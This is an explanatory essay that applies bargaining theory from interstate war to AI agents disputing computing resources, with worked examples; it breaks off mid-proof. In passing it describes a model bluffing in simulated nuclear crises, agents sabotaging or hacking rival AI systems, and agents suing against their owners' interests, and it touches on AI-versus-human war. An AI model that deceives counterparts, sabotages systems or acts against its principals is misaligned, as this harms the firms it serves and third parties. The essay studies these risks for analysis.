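# Uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about resolve among AI agents

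## Why agents that could settle still fight

In bargaining theory, uncertainty about capability means not knowing how strong the other side is, and uncertainty about resolve means not knowing how much the other side would bear to win. Either kind can lead two parties to fight over something they could have divided. Political scientists developed most of the theory to explain wars between states. AI safety researchers have since applied it to AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a language model, that plan a task, act on it with software tools, look at the result and repeat.

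AI agents have begun to deal with one another on behalf of different owners. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) expect an organisation's agents to meet more and more outside counterparties, both known and unknown. Agents built on language models are already entering procurement and contracting, the setting of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). In both, the parties want different things and have to agree on terms.

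### The bargaining range

Suppose two AI agents represent rival firms that claim the same pool of computing capacity, such as a block of time on a data centre's servers. The whole pool is worth 1. The agents can agree on a split, in which agent 1 takes a share x and agent 2 takes 1 − x, or they can enter a contest, which is any costly way of deciding a dispute by force or attrition instead of agreement. For now, the contest is a lawsuit.

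Agent 1 wins the contest with probability p, and agent 2 wins with probability 1 − p. The winner takes the whole pool, the loser gets nothing, and each side pays its own cost, c1 or c2, whether it wins or loses. The costs are fractions of what the pool is worth, so $50,000 in legal fees over a pool worth $1 million makes a cost of 0.05. Agent 1's expected payoff from the contest is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c1 = p − c1

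and agent 2's, by the same steps, is 1 − p − c2.

Each agent prefers any settlement that gives it more than its contest payoff. For agent 1, this means x > p − c1. For agent 2, it means 1 − x > 1 − p − c2, or x < p + c2. The shares between p − c1 and p + c2 form the bargaining range, the settlements that both agents prefer to a contest. The range has width c1 + c2, so it is nonempty whenever c1 + c2 is positive.

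Suppose agent 1 wins the lawsuit with probability p = 0.5, and suing costs each side 0.05 of the pool. Each agent then expects 0.45 from the lawsuit, so both do better with any settlement that gives agent 1 between 0.45 and 0.55. An even split gives each of them 0.5, while the lawsuit leaves them with 0.9 in total because 0.1 goes to the lawyers. If agent 1 were much stronger, with p = 0.8, the range would shift to between 0.75 and 0.85 but would be just as wide.

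Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, set out this model for two states in a territorial dispute. His result rests on three assumptions. First, p has one true value, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, the prize is divisible, as computing time is. His example of a prize that is hard to divide was the throne of Spain, though he noted that side payments, lotteries or taking turns could in principle make a compromise possible even there. Third, neither side prefers a gamble to a sure payoff of the same expected value.

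The assumption that bargainers don't like to gamble is most doubtful when the bargainer is software. Suppose agent 1's instructions treat anything short of the whole pool as failure. Half the pool is then worth nothing to it, while the lawsuit is still worth 0.45, so it will sue even though its owner would gladly have taken half. Fearon thought few heads of state had such preferences, since most want to keep what they have, but a badly written instruction could quickly produce them in an agent.

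### Fearon's puzzle

The bargaining range makes it puzzling that anyone fights. A contest wastes value, both sides know this before they start, and some split would leave both better off than fighting. Once the lawsuit is over, whichever firm won, both would have been better off if the loser had handed over the pool at the start, because neither would have paid legal fees. Fearon calls this inefficiency ex post, or "after the fact".

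An expected net gain is a common explanation for fighting, but it explains only why one side makes a demand, not why the other side refuses to settle. Suppose that agent 2 holds the whole pool, agent 1 has nothing, and each expects 0.45 from a lawsuit. Agent 1 expects to gain by suing, but agent 2 would keep more by giving up half the pool than by going to court. Fearon found the same gap in the argument that states fight because no higher authority stops them, since being free to fight doesn't give a state a reason to accept the losses.

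In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why intelligent, rational AGIs (AI systems with general abilities at or above the human level) would ever end up in costly conflict. They define costly conflict as an outcome to which every agent involved prefers some other outcome.

Fearon thought two explanations for why agents fight when they could settle held up well. One is the inability to commit. An agent may turn down a good deal because it expects the other side to break it later, for instance after growing stronger. The other is private information, something one agent knows about itself that the other does not, and has a reason to lie about.

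### Private information and the incentive to misrepresent

The hidden fact may concern an agent's strength or its willingness to bear costs. Suppose both agents know that p is 0.5 and that agent 1's cost is 0.05, but only agent 2 knows its own cost. A lawsuit costs 0.05 if agent 2's firm has lawyers on salary and 0.25 if it must hire outside counsel. These two possible versions of agent 2 are called its types.

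Suppose each type has probability one half, and both agents start with this belief and know that the other does too. This shared starting belief is called a common prior. It simplifies the analysis, but it is a strong assumption for two agents that have never met.

The last condition of the set-up is that agreements are voluntary, so either side can reject any settlement and go to a contest instead. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, use the same payoffs as Fearon and let each side refuse even after it has seen the terms and drawn whatever conclusions it can from the offer.

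Now agent 1 makes a single demand, and agent 2 either accepts it or goes to court. (If the two are worth the same to agent 2, assume that it accepts.)

| Agent 1 demands | Agent 2 with cost 0.05 | Agent 2 with cost 0.25 | Chance of a contest | Agent 1's expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | accepts | accepts | 0 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | fights | accepts | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | fights | fights | 1 | 0.45 |

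The demand of 0.55 is safe because both versions of agent 2 would accept it. The demand of 0.75 leaves agent 2 with 0.25. The version with expensive lawyers accepts, since a lawsuit is worth only 0.25 to it, but the version with cheap lawyers sues, since a lawsuit is worth 0.45 to it. So agent 1 gets 0.75 half the time and its lawsuit payoff of 0.45 the other half, which averages 0.60. That beats the safe 0.55, so agent 1 risks a lawsuit without any error of reasoning on either side, even though a lawsuit would leave both worse off than an even split. Fearon proved more generally that, under mild conditions on the odds, if the side making the demand has low enough costs of its own, its best demand always carries some risk of war.

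Fearon conceded the objection that private information is everywhere, yet most disputes end without a fight. The model can show only how the risk of a fight changes with the numbers, and in this example the risk changes quickly. If agent 1's own cost were 0.25 instead of 0.05, the bold demand would bring it 0.50 on average and it would choose the safe demand. It would also choose the safe demand if the chance of facing the version with expensive lawyers fell below one third.

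*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off between demanding better terms and risking refusal. It adds that more capable AI may not remove the problem by default, because the failure comes from incentives and would persist among very able bargainers. The table supports this, since agent 1 already makes the best possible use of what it knows. A demand set so that only some types accept it is a form of screening. In the bargaining theory behind *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, screening is a central feature of negotiation under private information, along with signalling and deliberate delay.

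Asking agent 2 what a lawsuit would cost it doesn't help agent 1, because agent 2 has a reason to lie if its lawyers are expensive. If agent 1 believed the answer, it would demand 0.55 of the pool from an agent that claimed cheap lawyers and 0.75 from one that admitted to expensive ones. An agent with expensive lawyers would therefore gain 0.20 of the pool by claiming cheap ones. Agent 2 would claim cheap lawyers either way, so agent 1 learns nothing from the answer and its best demand is still 0.75. If agent 2 does have cheap lawyers, the two end up in court even though it told the truth.

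Fearon proved that in any equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone), agent 1 makes the same demand whatever message it receives, and a contest is as likely as it would be without messages. This holds however many messages agent 2 can choose from, as long as sending one does not itself reduce agent 2's payoff and agent 1 does not pick its demand at random.

An agent can bluff about strength in the same way. Suppose agent 2 would win half the time but persuades agent 1 that it would win 70% of the time. The largest demand that looks safe to agent 1 then drops from 0.55 to 0.35. Fearon noted that states sometimes do the opposite and hide their strength or willingness to fight, because showing it would give away a military advantage or make them look like the aggressor.

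His main historical case is July 1914. Germany had secretly backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia, and on 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written that some "blustering in St. Petersburg" was certain to come. Russia would have issued the same warning whether it meant to fight or back down, so the German leaders had little reason to believe it.

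Language models, too, can say one thing and do another. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), several models played opposing sides in simulated nuclear crises. Over 21 games, Anthropic's Claude matched its actions to its signals 84% of the time at low levels of escalation and bluffed, doing less than it had signalled, 13% of the time. At middle levels it did more than it had signalled 70% of the time and bluffed only 3% of the time. A rival that took these signals at face value would sometimes have expected too much, but at the more dangerous middle levels it would mostly have expected too little. Twenty-one games of role-play with one model are thin evidence about agents that negotiate over servers. In these games, though, Claude's signals were mostly honest when little was at stake and unreliable when more was, and a rival could not have corrected for that by discounting every threat.

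### From wars between states to contests between AI agents

AI agents can be in conflict without going to war. Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome that some alternative would improve on for one agent without making another worse off, and they count lawsuits and the depletion of a shared resource along with warfare. Of these, litigation fits the model most closely. Fearon noted that his analysis parallels economists' work on why some legal disputes go to trial instead of settling.

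Sabotage also fits the model. Hammond and colleagues mention hacking a rival AI system to limit its resources or its capacity to operate, and in that case p depends on the attacker's skill and the victim's defences. In a race to seize a resource, each agent takes what it can before the other does, and the cost is whatever it spends on speed. A price war, in which two selling agents undercut each other until one firm leaves the market, has the same structure, with lost profit as the cost. But settling a price war may amount to collusion against customers, which Hammond and colleagues treat as a failure in its own right. The model leaves out harm to customers because it counts only the two bargainers' losses as waste.

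Fearon and his successors developed this theory for states, and two features of states may not apply to AI agents. The first is that nobody can hold a state to a promise not to use force. Fey and Ramsay therefore require agreements to be voluntary throughout, whereas standard economic models assume that a party cannot back out of a contract it has accepted. Two firms in the same country are closer to the economists' case, since a court can enforce a signed split of the pool. Fey and Ramsay's condition fits better in what Reid and colleagues call open environments, where agents operate through public infrastructure and no central authority governs them.

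The second feature is that Fearon treated each state as a single actor that bears the losses from its own wars. He deliberately set aside leaders who start wars while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. An AI agent that bargains for a firm may resemble such a leader, because the firm pays the legal fees. If the agent's instructions tell it to secure as much of the pool as possible and leave out the fees, it treats going to court as free. When both agents have such instructions, the range of splits they would both accept in the worked case shrinks from 0.45 to 0.55 down to the single point 0.5. If each agent then rates its chance of winning even slightly above one half, no split satisfies both, and the firms go to court.

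## Capability and resolve, defined and told apart

An agent whose instructions leave out legal fees sues more readily, but it is no more likely to win. In the model, its cost c has fallen and p has stayed the same.

Capability is whatever affects p. In a lawsuit that could be a better legal argument, and in a contest of sabotage it could be skill at breaking into the rival's systems. Fey and Ramsay make p depend on the strength of both sides, so an agent that knows its own strength must also know its rival's to know p. Capability is also specific to the contest, since an agent that is good at sabotage may be poor at law.

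Resolve is how much an agent would endure for what is at stake. An agent has more resolve when its cost of fighting is lower relative to the value of the prize. The term c in Fearon's model is this relative cost, so two states that see little to gain from beating each other have a large c even if neither expects much damage.

### Why an unknown prize value is an unknown cost

In the worked case, agent 1 did not know whether agent 2's firm had cheap or expensive lawyers. Suppose instead that agent 1 knows the lawsuit would cost agent 2's firm $50,000, but does not know what the computing pool is worth to that firm. The pool is worth $1 million to the firm if it needs the servers for a product launch, and $200,000 if it would only run routine jobs on them.

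Write V for this value and K for the legal fees. In dollars, agent 2 expects (1 − p)V − K from the lawsuit. Dividing by V turns this into a share of the pool:

1 − p − K/V

The relative cost K/V is 0.05 if the firm has a launch coming and 0.25 if it does not. These are the same two values as with the cheap and expensive lawyers, so agent 1 faces the same choice of demands with the same payoffs. Dividing by V changes none of agent 2's decisions, because it rescales the settlement along with the lawsuit. Agent 2 accepts a demand x when (1 − x)V is at least (1 − p)V − K, and the result is the same in dollars or in shares of V. Fey and Ramsay make this point in a footnote, and it is why political scientists treat not knowing a rival's costs and not knowing how much the rival cares as the same problem.

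The step works only if V is a fact about agent 2 alone. If agent 2 knows that the data centre will close next month, the pool is worth less to both firms, and agent 1 has misjudged its own stake in the dispute as well as agent 2's.

### The separating test

One question separates the two kinds of secret. If agent 1 learned what agent 2 is hiding, would agent 1's own expected payoff from a contest change? If it would not, economists speak of private values, and the secret concerns resolve. If it would, the values are interdependent, and the secret is normally a capability. Leventoğlu (2011), in *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation*, puts the difference plainly: a side's cost of war determines only its own payoff from war, whereas a hidden fact about the odds determines both sides' payoffs. (Leventoğlu calls the second situation "common values".)

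In the starting case, agent 1 and its rival each have a cost of 0.05 and an even chance of winning.

| What agent 1 learns about agent 2 | Agent 1's chance of winning | Agent 1's payoff from a contest | Largest demand agent 2 would accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing new | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Its lawyers are expensive, so its cost is 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| It holds a document that lets it win 70% of the time | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

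The last column changes in both cases, so agent 1 would like to know its rival's type in either one, and that alone does not distinguish capability from resolve. When agent 1 could not tell cheap lawyers from expensive ones, its best demand brought it 0.60 on average. If it could match its demand to the version it faced, the average would be 0.65. Knowing a rival's resolve helps an agent bargain, but it does not change the value of going to court.

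This matters once the agents start making offers, because an offer can reveal something about the sender. Suppose agent 2 is equally likely to be strong or weak, and agent 1 would win in court 30% of the time against the strong version and 70% against the weak one. Before any bargaining, agent 1 expects 0.45 from court, so it would accept half the pool. Then agent 2 offers half. A strong agent 2 expects 0.65 from court and would never offer that much, so agent 2 must be weak. Agent 1 now expects 0.65 from court and rejects an offer it would have accepted before. This could not happen if agent 2 were hiding only its legal costs, because agent 1 would still expect 0.45 from court whatever it inferred about those costs.

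Silence about strength can also have the opposite effect. Leventoğlu studies a state that knows the odds of winning and can set the terms of bargaining. If the state makes the same offer whether it is strong or weak, its opponent learns nothing about the odds. A strong opponent may then accept terms it would have refused had it known them.

Interdependence concerns payoffs and is distinct from correlation between the secrets themselves. Fey and Ramsay assume that each side's strength is statistically independent of the other's, even though both strengths enter both payoffs. That assumption is doubtful for two AI agents built on the same language model, since each could treat what it knows about itself as a clue to the other. Such a clue would help agent 1 guess agent 2's costs, but it would not make those costs part of agent 1's payoff.

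### Hitler's Germany and the war of 1973

Fey and Ramsay illustrate uncertainty about resolve with Britain in the 1930s. The Foreign Office was relatively well informed about the balance of power in Europe and German armaments, they write, but it was unsure of Hitler's intentions and how far he would go to get the territory he wanted. Learning exactly how much he would risk would have changed British officials' view of which concessions, if any, would avoid a war with Germany, but it would have given them no reason to revise their odds of winning one. The uncertainty ran in both directions. Fearon lists among the common explanations of the war that Hitler misjudged how willing Britain and France were to resist his drive to the east.

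Their example of uncertainty about capability is Egypt and Syria's 1973 attack on Israel. The war of 1967 had left little doubt that Israel would defend itself resolutely. But the attackers did not know how effectively the Israeli army would respond to a surprise war on two fronts, and the Syrian leadership thought its military build-up had put it in a strong position to retake the Golan Heights. Accurate information about how effectively Israel would respond would have changed what Egypt and Syria themselves could expect from attacking.

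The 1973 case is the clearer of the two, because in the Hitler case "intentions" covers both how much he wanted and how much he would sacrifice to get it, and only the second is resolve.

### When resolve helps to win

The test gives a clear answer in a lawsuit because a judge decides the case without regard to how much either firm minds paying its lawyers. But many contests have no judge. In a price war, for example, the winner is whichever side is still selling when the other gives up.

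Suppose agent 1 loses 2% of a market's value in each month of a price war and plans to hold out for eight months. Agent 2 will hold out for four months if the losses hurt it badly and twelve if they don't. In the first case, agent 1 wins the market after four months, for a net gain of 92% of its value. In the second, agent 1 gives up after eight months, having lost 16%. Only agent 2 knows how much loss it would bear, which is resolve by definition, yet this determines agent 1's payoff.

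Fearon's article treats willingness to fight a long war as a matter of both capability and resolve. He lists a population's willingness to do so among the private information that could make two states disagree about their chances of victory. Two pages later, he gives Japan's 1941 misjudgement of American willingness to fight a long war in the Pacific as an example of miscalculated resolve. Both classifications are reasonable, because willingness to keep fighting helps decide the outcome of a long war.

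Fey and Ramsay argue that their results still hold when the payoff from war depends on how long the two sides choose to fight, because a side can change its payoff only by bearing the costs of more rounds of fighting. This argument covers wars in which fighting longer only adds to the costs. It is less convincing when fighting longer also changes who wins, because p can then no longer be common knowledge while costs stay hidden.

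Resolve can also determine who gives way while leaving p unchanged. In Fearon's 1994 model, two states wait each other out before a war starts. As Fey and Ramsay describe it, a state with low costs waits and then fights, while a state with high costs waits and then quits. Endurance settles the crisis but does not affect the odds of winning the war, so the costs remain private values.

An AI agent with many copies or backups raises the same difficulty. Losing one running copy may do it little harm, and if so, it has high resolve. Whether it also has high capability depends on what the backups do. Suppose agent 1's sabotage would disable agent 2 half the time and so win agent 1 the pool. If agent 2's backups only preserve its records, agent 2 still loses the pool after a successful attack, so the backups raise its resolve but not its capability. Agent 1's payoff stays at 0.45. If the backups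 let agent 2 resume work and keep the pool after half of the successful attacks, agent 1's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.25 and its payoff from 0.45 to 0.20. A rival that knows only that backups exist does not know which kind they are.

Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems. Such immunity would bear on both resolve and capability, because it would spare an AI the losses from those weapons and remove one way humans might win.

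Efficiency gains are easier to classify. If new software cuts agent 2's legal bill from 0.25 to 0.05 of the pool and changes nothing else, agent 1's payoff from court stays the same. The gain therefore counts as resolve, even though agent 2 wants the pool no more than before and most people would call better software a capability. If the firm spends the savings on more lawyers and its case improves, p changes and the gain counts as capability. Resolve here depends on relative cost, which includes anything that makes fighting cheaper for the agent, so it differs from the everyday sense of determination.

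### Patience, risk and spite

Patience usually behaves like resolve. If the verdict in an even lawsuit comes after a year but the fees are due now, an agent that values next year's servers at 90% of today's expects 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.40, and one that values them at 60% expects 0.25. They act as if they had relative costs of 0.10 and 0.25 in a lawsuit with an immediate verdict. An agent's patience doesn't change its opponent's chance of winning in court, but it would in a price war, for the same reason that endurance does.

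An agent's attitude to risk is private too, since agent 1's chances in court do not depend on whether agent 2 likes gambling. But it does not reduce neatly to a relative cost. Fearon notes that a dislike of gambling leaves room for a deal even when fighting costs nothing. Suppose instead that agent 2 likes gambling, and that its satisfaction is the square of its share, so half the pool gives it a quarter of the satisfaction of the whole. Court is then worth 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.45 to agent 2, and it would need a sure share of about 0.67 to match that. Agent 1 will not take less than 0.45 of the pool. The two minimums add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole pool, so no deal exists.

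Agent 2 behaves as if its relative cost were −0.17, that is, as if fighting itself were a benefit. This figure depends on its chance of winning. If that chance were 0.9, the same taste for risk would act like a relative cost of only −0.02, so an estimate of the agent's "resolve" from one dispute would be wrong for another with different odds.

Clifton and colleagues list spite, along with a taste for risk, among the preferences that shrink the range of outcomes an agent would rather have than conflict. A spiteful agent counts some of its rival's losses as gains, which makes fighting more attractive to it. If agent 2 hides its spite, agent 1's payoff from court does not change, so agent 1's uncertainty is about resolve. But the spite also makes agent 2's payoff depend on agent 1's legal cost, the model's standard example of a private value. If agent 2 values each unit of agent 1's losses at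 half a unit of its own gain, an even lawsuit is worth 0.475 to agent 2 when agent 1's cost is 0.05, and 0.575 when agent 1's cost is 0.25. The division into private and interdependent values assumes that each side cares only about its own share and its own costs.

### Refusals and owners

Developers train many AI systems to refuse harmful requests. An absolute refusal looks like a question of willingness, and so of resolve, but it works as a missing capability, at least in contests where the forbidden means would have helped. Suppose agent 2 has the skill to sabotage agent 1's systems but its training leads it to refuse. If agent 2 would win half the time with sabotage and only 20% of the time without it, agent 1's payoff rises from 0.45 to 0.75 when it learns of the refusal. The refusal would make no difference in a lawsuit, where sabotage wouldn't help.

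A reluctance that the agent can overcome instead lowers its resolve. If agent 2 would eventually use sabotage but counts doing so as a loss, the scruple leaves p unchanged and raises only agent 2's own cost. It is therefore useful for a rival to know whether the agent would act, which a test of skill alone would not reveal.

An agent and the firm it bargains for can also have different resolve. The firm that values the pool at $200,000 and faces $50,000 in fees has a relative cost of 0.25, so it would accept a quarter of the pool to stay out of court. If its agent's instructions ignore the fees, the agent's relative cost is zero and it will hold out for half. Agent 1 needs to know the agent's resolve if the agent alone decides whether to sue, and the firm's resolve if the firm has to approve any lawsuit.

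In a third arrangement, which is likely in practice, the agent may sue but the owner can call off the suit when the bills arrive. Suppose an owner with high costs would do this half the time. Agent 1 then wins outright in those cases and wins half of the rest, which raises its overall chance to 0.75 and its payoff from 0.45 to 0.70. The owner's hidden resolve is now part of p, as it was in the price war, because the owner can quit before the judge rules.

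### Aims, commitments and the power to hurt

An agent's aims, meaning what it wants, are neither capability nor resolve. *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel and Bils 2018) treats uncertainty about how much of a rival a state wants to conquer as a third kind, alongside uncertainty about power and resolve. It also finds that this uncertainty is mathematically equivalent to uncertainty about the chance of victory when one side makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer.

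The computing pool shows how this can happen. Suppose that agent 2 wants only 60% of the pool if it wins, rather than all of it, and leaves the rest to agent 1. Agent 1's payoff from an even lawsuit becomes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.65, and agent 2's becomes 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.25. These are the same payoffs as in a winner-takes-all lawsuit that agent 1 wins 70% of the time. So agent 1's answer to the test question is yes, even though agent 2 is no weaker and its costs have not changed.

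The equivalence holds for that simple form of bargaining, but one shouldn't rely on it too heavily. Schultz and Goemans (2019), in *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war*, observe that states could in principle bargain over all of their combined territory but have historically bargained within much narrower limits. Being unsure how much Hitler wants is different from being unsure how well he would fight, even if a simple model represents both with the same equations.

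The power to hurt is a similar case. If agent 2 can triple agent 1's legal costs by flooding it with paperwork, without affecting the verdict, agent 1's payoff drops from 0.45 to 0.35 while p stays at 0.5. This power is not a capability by the definition, but it makes values interdependent and so behaves like one in bargaining. When the definition and the test disagree, the test is the better guide to how the bargaining will go.

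Commitments are what an agent has bound itself to do. Suppose both agents know all the facts, with even odds and costs of 0.05 each, and each has bound itself in advance to reject anything below 0.52 of the pool. They will go to court, although each would be better off with half. Clifton and colleagues class this as a separate cause of conflict: agents that do not know what others will commit to may each choose a narrow set of acceptable deals, and the sets may fail to overlap. (This is nearly the reverse of Fearon's inability to commit.)

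Outsiders can't easily tell a committed agent from one with high resolve, since both refuse the same offers. But the resolved agent refuses a low offer because it prefers the lawsuit, while the committed agent may refuse an offer it would rather have taken. Clifton and colleagues describe a case in between, the unforgiving agent, which would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. It behaves like a committed agent, but it never chose a commitment, and it really does prefer conflict to the settlements it refuses.

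### Ability and willingness as one secret

Writers on AI conflict do not always distinguish capability from resolve. Clifton and colleagues define private information as information about an agent's "willingness or ability to engage in conflict", and give as examples how costly an agent considers conflict and how strong its military is. The single category is defensible for their purpose, which is to list the reasons why rational agents fight. Fearon himself traced miscalculations of both power and will to private information.

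Treating uncertainty about capability and uncertainty about resolve as one problem causes trouble when we ask what would stop agents from fighting, rather than why they fight. An offer can change a rival's estimate of its own prospects when capability is uncertain, but not when only resolve is. Fey and Ramsay also show that secrets about strength make peace harder to guarantee than secrets about cost. The distinction also affects what evidence an agent should ask for. Clifton and colleagues ask how hard it would be for an agent to prove how much its utility function values conflict relative to peace. That question is about resolve, and an agent could not answer it just by demonstrating its strength.

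Goldstein's model leaves out resolve. He describes an information failure as a disagreement about the chance of victory, and he assumes that war destroys the same proportion d of the resources at stake for both sides. With even odds and d at 20%, war is worth 0.4 to the humans and 0.4 to the AI. Goldstein also remarks that AI systems may attach little value to physical resources or territory, but he uses this to argue that the odds would be hard to estimate. It could also make the AI's losses from war hard to estimate. If the destroyed fifth consisted of things the AI had no use for, war would be worth 0.5 to it. Humans who assumed that it shared their losses might offer it a deal worth 0.45 and expect it to accept. It would refuse, and the two sides could go to war even though they agreed on the odds.

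## Which uncertainty makes peace harder to guarantee

In the opening example, agent 1 made a single demand and agent 2 had to accept it or sue. The firms could instead have had their agents trade offers for a week, talk to a mediator in private or go to an arbitrator. If the single demand caused the lawsuit, a better procedure might have prevented it.

Fey and Ramsay asked whether any procedure could guarantee peace, meaning that no possible pair of types would ever end up in a contest. Some procedure always can if the agents hide only their costs from a contest, but none can if they hide their strength and those costs are low.

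This generality matters because a finding about one bargaining procedure may not hold under another. In the standard model where two states take turns making offers, a state cannot go to war in a round when it makes the offer. When Leventoğlu and Tarar removed that restriction in 2008, an outcome with no risk of war became possible. Fey and Ramsay point out that crises have no natural rules that a model could adopt for who proposes first, whether a mediator takes part, or whether a state may attack after its own proposal has succeeded. Two AI agents from different firms may face the same open questions when they first meet.

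### The revelation principle

To study all procedures at once, Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle, a result that the economist Roger Myerson proved in 1979.

A clerk could play the procedure for the two agents, knowing its rules and how each type of each agent behaves under them in equilibrium. Each agent privately reports its type, and the clerk makes the moves that type would have made. Lying to the clerk gets an agent whatever it would have got by acting like a different type under the original rules, and no type gains by doing that in equilibrium. Both agents can therefore tell the truth, and the outcomes are the same as before.

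In the opening example, agent 1's best demand was 0.75 of the pool. The clerk would send the case to court if agent 2 reported cheap lawyers, and would give agent 2 the remaining 0.25 if it reported expensive ones. With cheap lawyers, agent 2 gets 0.45 by telling the truth and 0.25 by lying. With expensive lawyers, it gets 0.25 either way, because a lawsuit is also worth 0.25 to it. Agent 2 had a reason to exaggerate when agent 1 simply asked about its costs, but here a claim of cheap lawyers leads to court, so exaggerating gains it nothing.

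Fey and Ramsay illustrate the principle with a crisis in which one state may challenge another, the other may give in or resist, and the challenger may then fight or back down. Each state's cost of war is either high or low. The clerk's version of this crisis is a table with four entries, one for each pair of reports, and war follows only if both states report a low cost. A crisis with hundreds of possible moves would still reduce to four entries if each state had two types.

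The clerk doesn't have to exist. The principle is useful because if no truthful-reporting arrangement can guarantee peace while keeping agreements voluntary, then no other procedure can either.

### When agents hide only their costs

Now suppose only agent 1 knows its legal cost, which is 0.05 or 0.25 with equal probability. Agent 2's cost is 0.05, and both know that p is 0.5. An arbitrator always awards each agent half the pool, whatever they say about their costs. Court is worth 0.45 to agent 2, and it is worth 0.45 to agent 1 if its cost is low and 0.25 if its cost is high. Both agents therefore accept half in either case, without agent 2 ever learning agent 1's cost.

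Fey and Ramsay prove that the same award always keeps the peace when both sides know agent 1's chance of winning, p, and hide only their costs. Agent 1 gets a share p and agent 2 gets 1 − p. Fighting would give each agent its chance of winning minus a cost, so neither can do better than the award, whatever its cost.

This award gives an agent nothing extra for being more resolved, and no peaceful procedure can change that. If the arbitrator tried to give agent 1 a share of 0.52 when it had cheap lawyers and 0.48 when it had expensive ones, agent 1 would always claim to have cheap lawyers. The clerk in the earlier example could deter that lie by sending the case to court, but a procedure that never ends in court cannot, so every type must expect the same settlement.

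If costs can be as low as zero, that settlement must give agent 1 exactly p on average. An agent 1 with no legal costs would sue if it expected less than p, so every type of agent 1 must get at least p. By the same reasoning, every type of agent 2 must get at least 1 − p, and these two shares add up to the whole prize.

This let Fey and Ramsay settle a question about an unsolved game of Leventoğlu and Tarar's, in which both sides have hidden costs. Leventoğlu and Tarar had conjectured that the game would have a peaceful outcome in which the states split the prize according to p, perhaps after some delay. If costs can be close to zero, they must be right about the split. But delay is impossible, because a prize received later is worth less, and the two sides together need its full value to keep the peace.

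The result also implies that more resolved agents can expect to do better than less resolved ones only if the procedure sometimes ends in a contest. Fey and Ramsay show that this trade-off appears in every procedure. An agent with lower costs of fighting does at least as well as one with higher costs, and it faces at least as high a chance of a contest. So a firm that wants to profit from its agent's resolve has to accept some lawsuits.

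*Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion about leaders who bargain on behalf of a state. If war must be averted, leaders have no incentive to reveal what they know through audience costs (the penalty they would face at home for backing down in public). They all adopt whichever strategy brings the largest bargaining gains. The paper also finds that a leader's bias changes the scope for peace, because it changes the state's expected payoff from war. An AI agent whose instructions leave out its owner's legal fees is biased in this way.

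### When agents hide their strength

Suppose instead that the costs are known to be 0.05 each, and that only agent 1 knows whether its case is strong or weak. The two are equally likely, and agent 1 would win with probability 0.7 if its case is strong and 0.3 if it is weak. Everything else is as before.

| What court is worth | Agent 1 hides its cost | Agent 1 hides its strength |
| --- | --- | --- |
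| To the tougher version of agent 1 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| To the other version of agent 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| To agent 2, against the tougher version | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| To agent 2, against the other version | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| To agent 2, before it knows which it faces | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| To the tougher version and an uninformed agent 2, added together | 0.90 | 1.10 |

If agent 2 knew agent 1's strength, the two could always reach a deal. Both would accept any split that gave agent 1 between 0.65 and 0.75 if it were strong, or between 0.25 and 0.35 if it were weak. But the arbitrator can learn agent 1's strength only from agent 1. A strong agent 1 needs at least 0.65 to stay out of court, and a weak one can get the same share by saying that it is strong. Agent 1 must therefore get at least 0.65 whether it is strong or weak, which leaves agent 2 with at most 0.35.

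Agent 2 would accept 0.35 if it knew agent 1 was strong. But both versions of agent 1 get the same award, so agent 2 can't tell from the award which version it faces. It still expects 0.45 from court, so it sues. Mediation can't fix this, because strong agent 1 and agent 2 together want 1.10 of a pool worth 1.

The extra 0.10 arises because the two agents value the same lawsuit with different information. Strong agent 1 knows that its chance of winning is 0.7, while agent 2 thinks agent 1 might be weak. If neither agent knew agent 1's strength, each would expect 0.45 from court and would accept half the pool.

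Fey and Ramsay prove the general result for two agents that each hide their strength. Take the strongest possible version of agent 1 and average its chance of winning over all the versions of agent 2 it might meet. Call this average q1, and define q2 in the same way for the strongest agent 2. If

c1 + c2 < q1 + q2 − 1

then no procedure with voluntary agreements can guarantee peace. In the example, q1 is 0.7. Agent 2 has only one version, whose average chance of winning is 0.5, so the right-hand side is 0.2. The costs add up to only 0.1.

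The two agents' average estimates of their chances of winning can add up to more than 100% without either making an error. Suppose each agent is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong agent beats a weak one 70% of the time, and equal agents have even odds. A strong agent then expects to win 60% of the time, because half its rivals are strong and half are weak. When two strong agents meet, their expectations add up to 120%, although the true odds are even. In *Mechanism design goes to war*, Fey and Ramsay (2009) make the same point for a continuous range of strengths, where two agents of the strongest type are each almost sure of being the stronger one.

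### The proof step by step

The proof shows that if a perfectly peaceful procedure exists, the costs must be at least q1 + q2 − 1.

1. By the revelation principle, if some procedure always keeps the peace, then so does some arrangement in which both agents report their strength truthfully.
2. Strength affects an agent's payoff only in a contest, and this arrangement never leads to one. Every version of agent 1 therefore prefers whichever report brings the highest average settlement. They can all be truthful only if every report brings the same average. Call it U1, and call agent 2's average U2.
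3. Each settlement divides the whole prize, so the two shares always add up to 1. The averages do too, so U1 + U2 = 1.
4. The strongest agent 1 must prefer each settlement it receives to a contest, given what it infers from the terms. Some settlements will make it more confident of winning and others less, but its revised estimates must average out to q1, the estimate it started with. So U1 is at least q1 − c1. By the same argument, U2 is at least q2 − c2.
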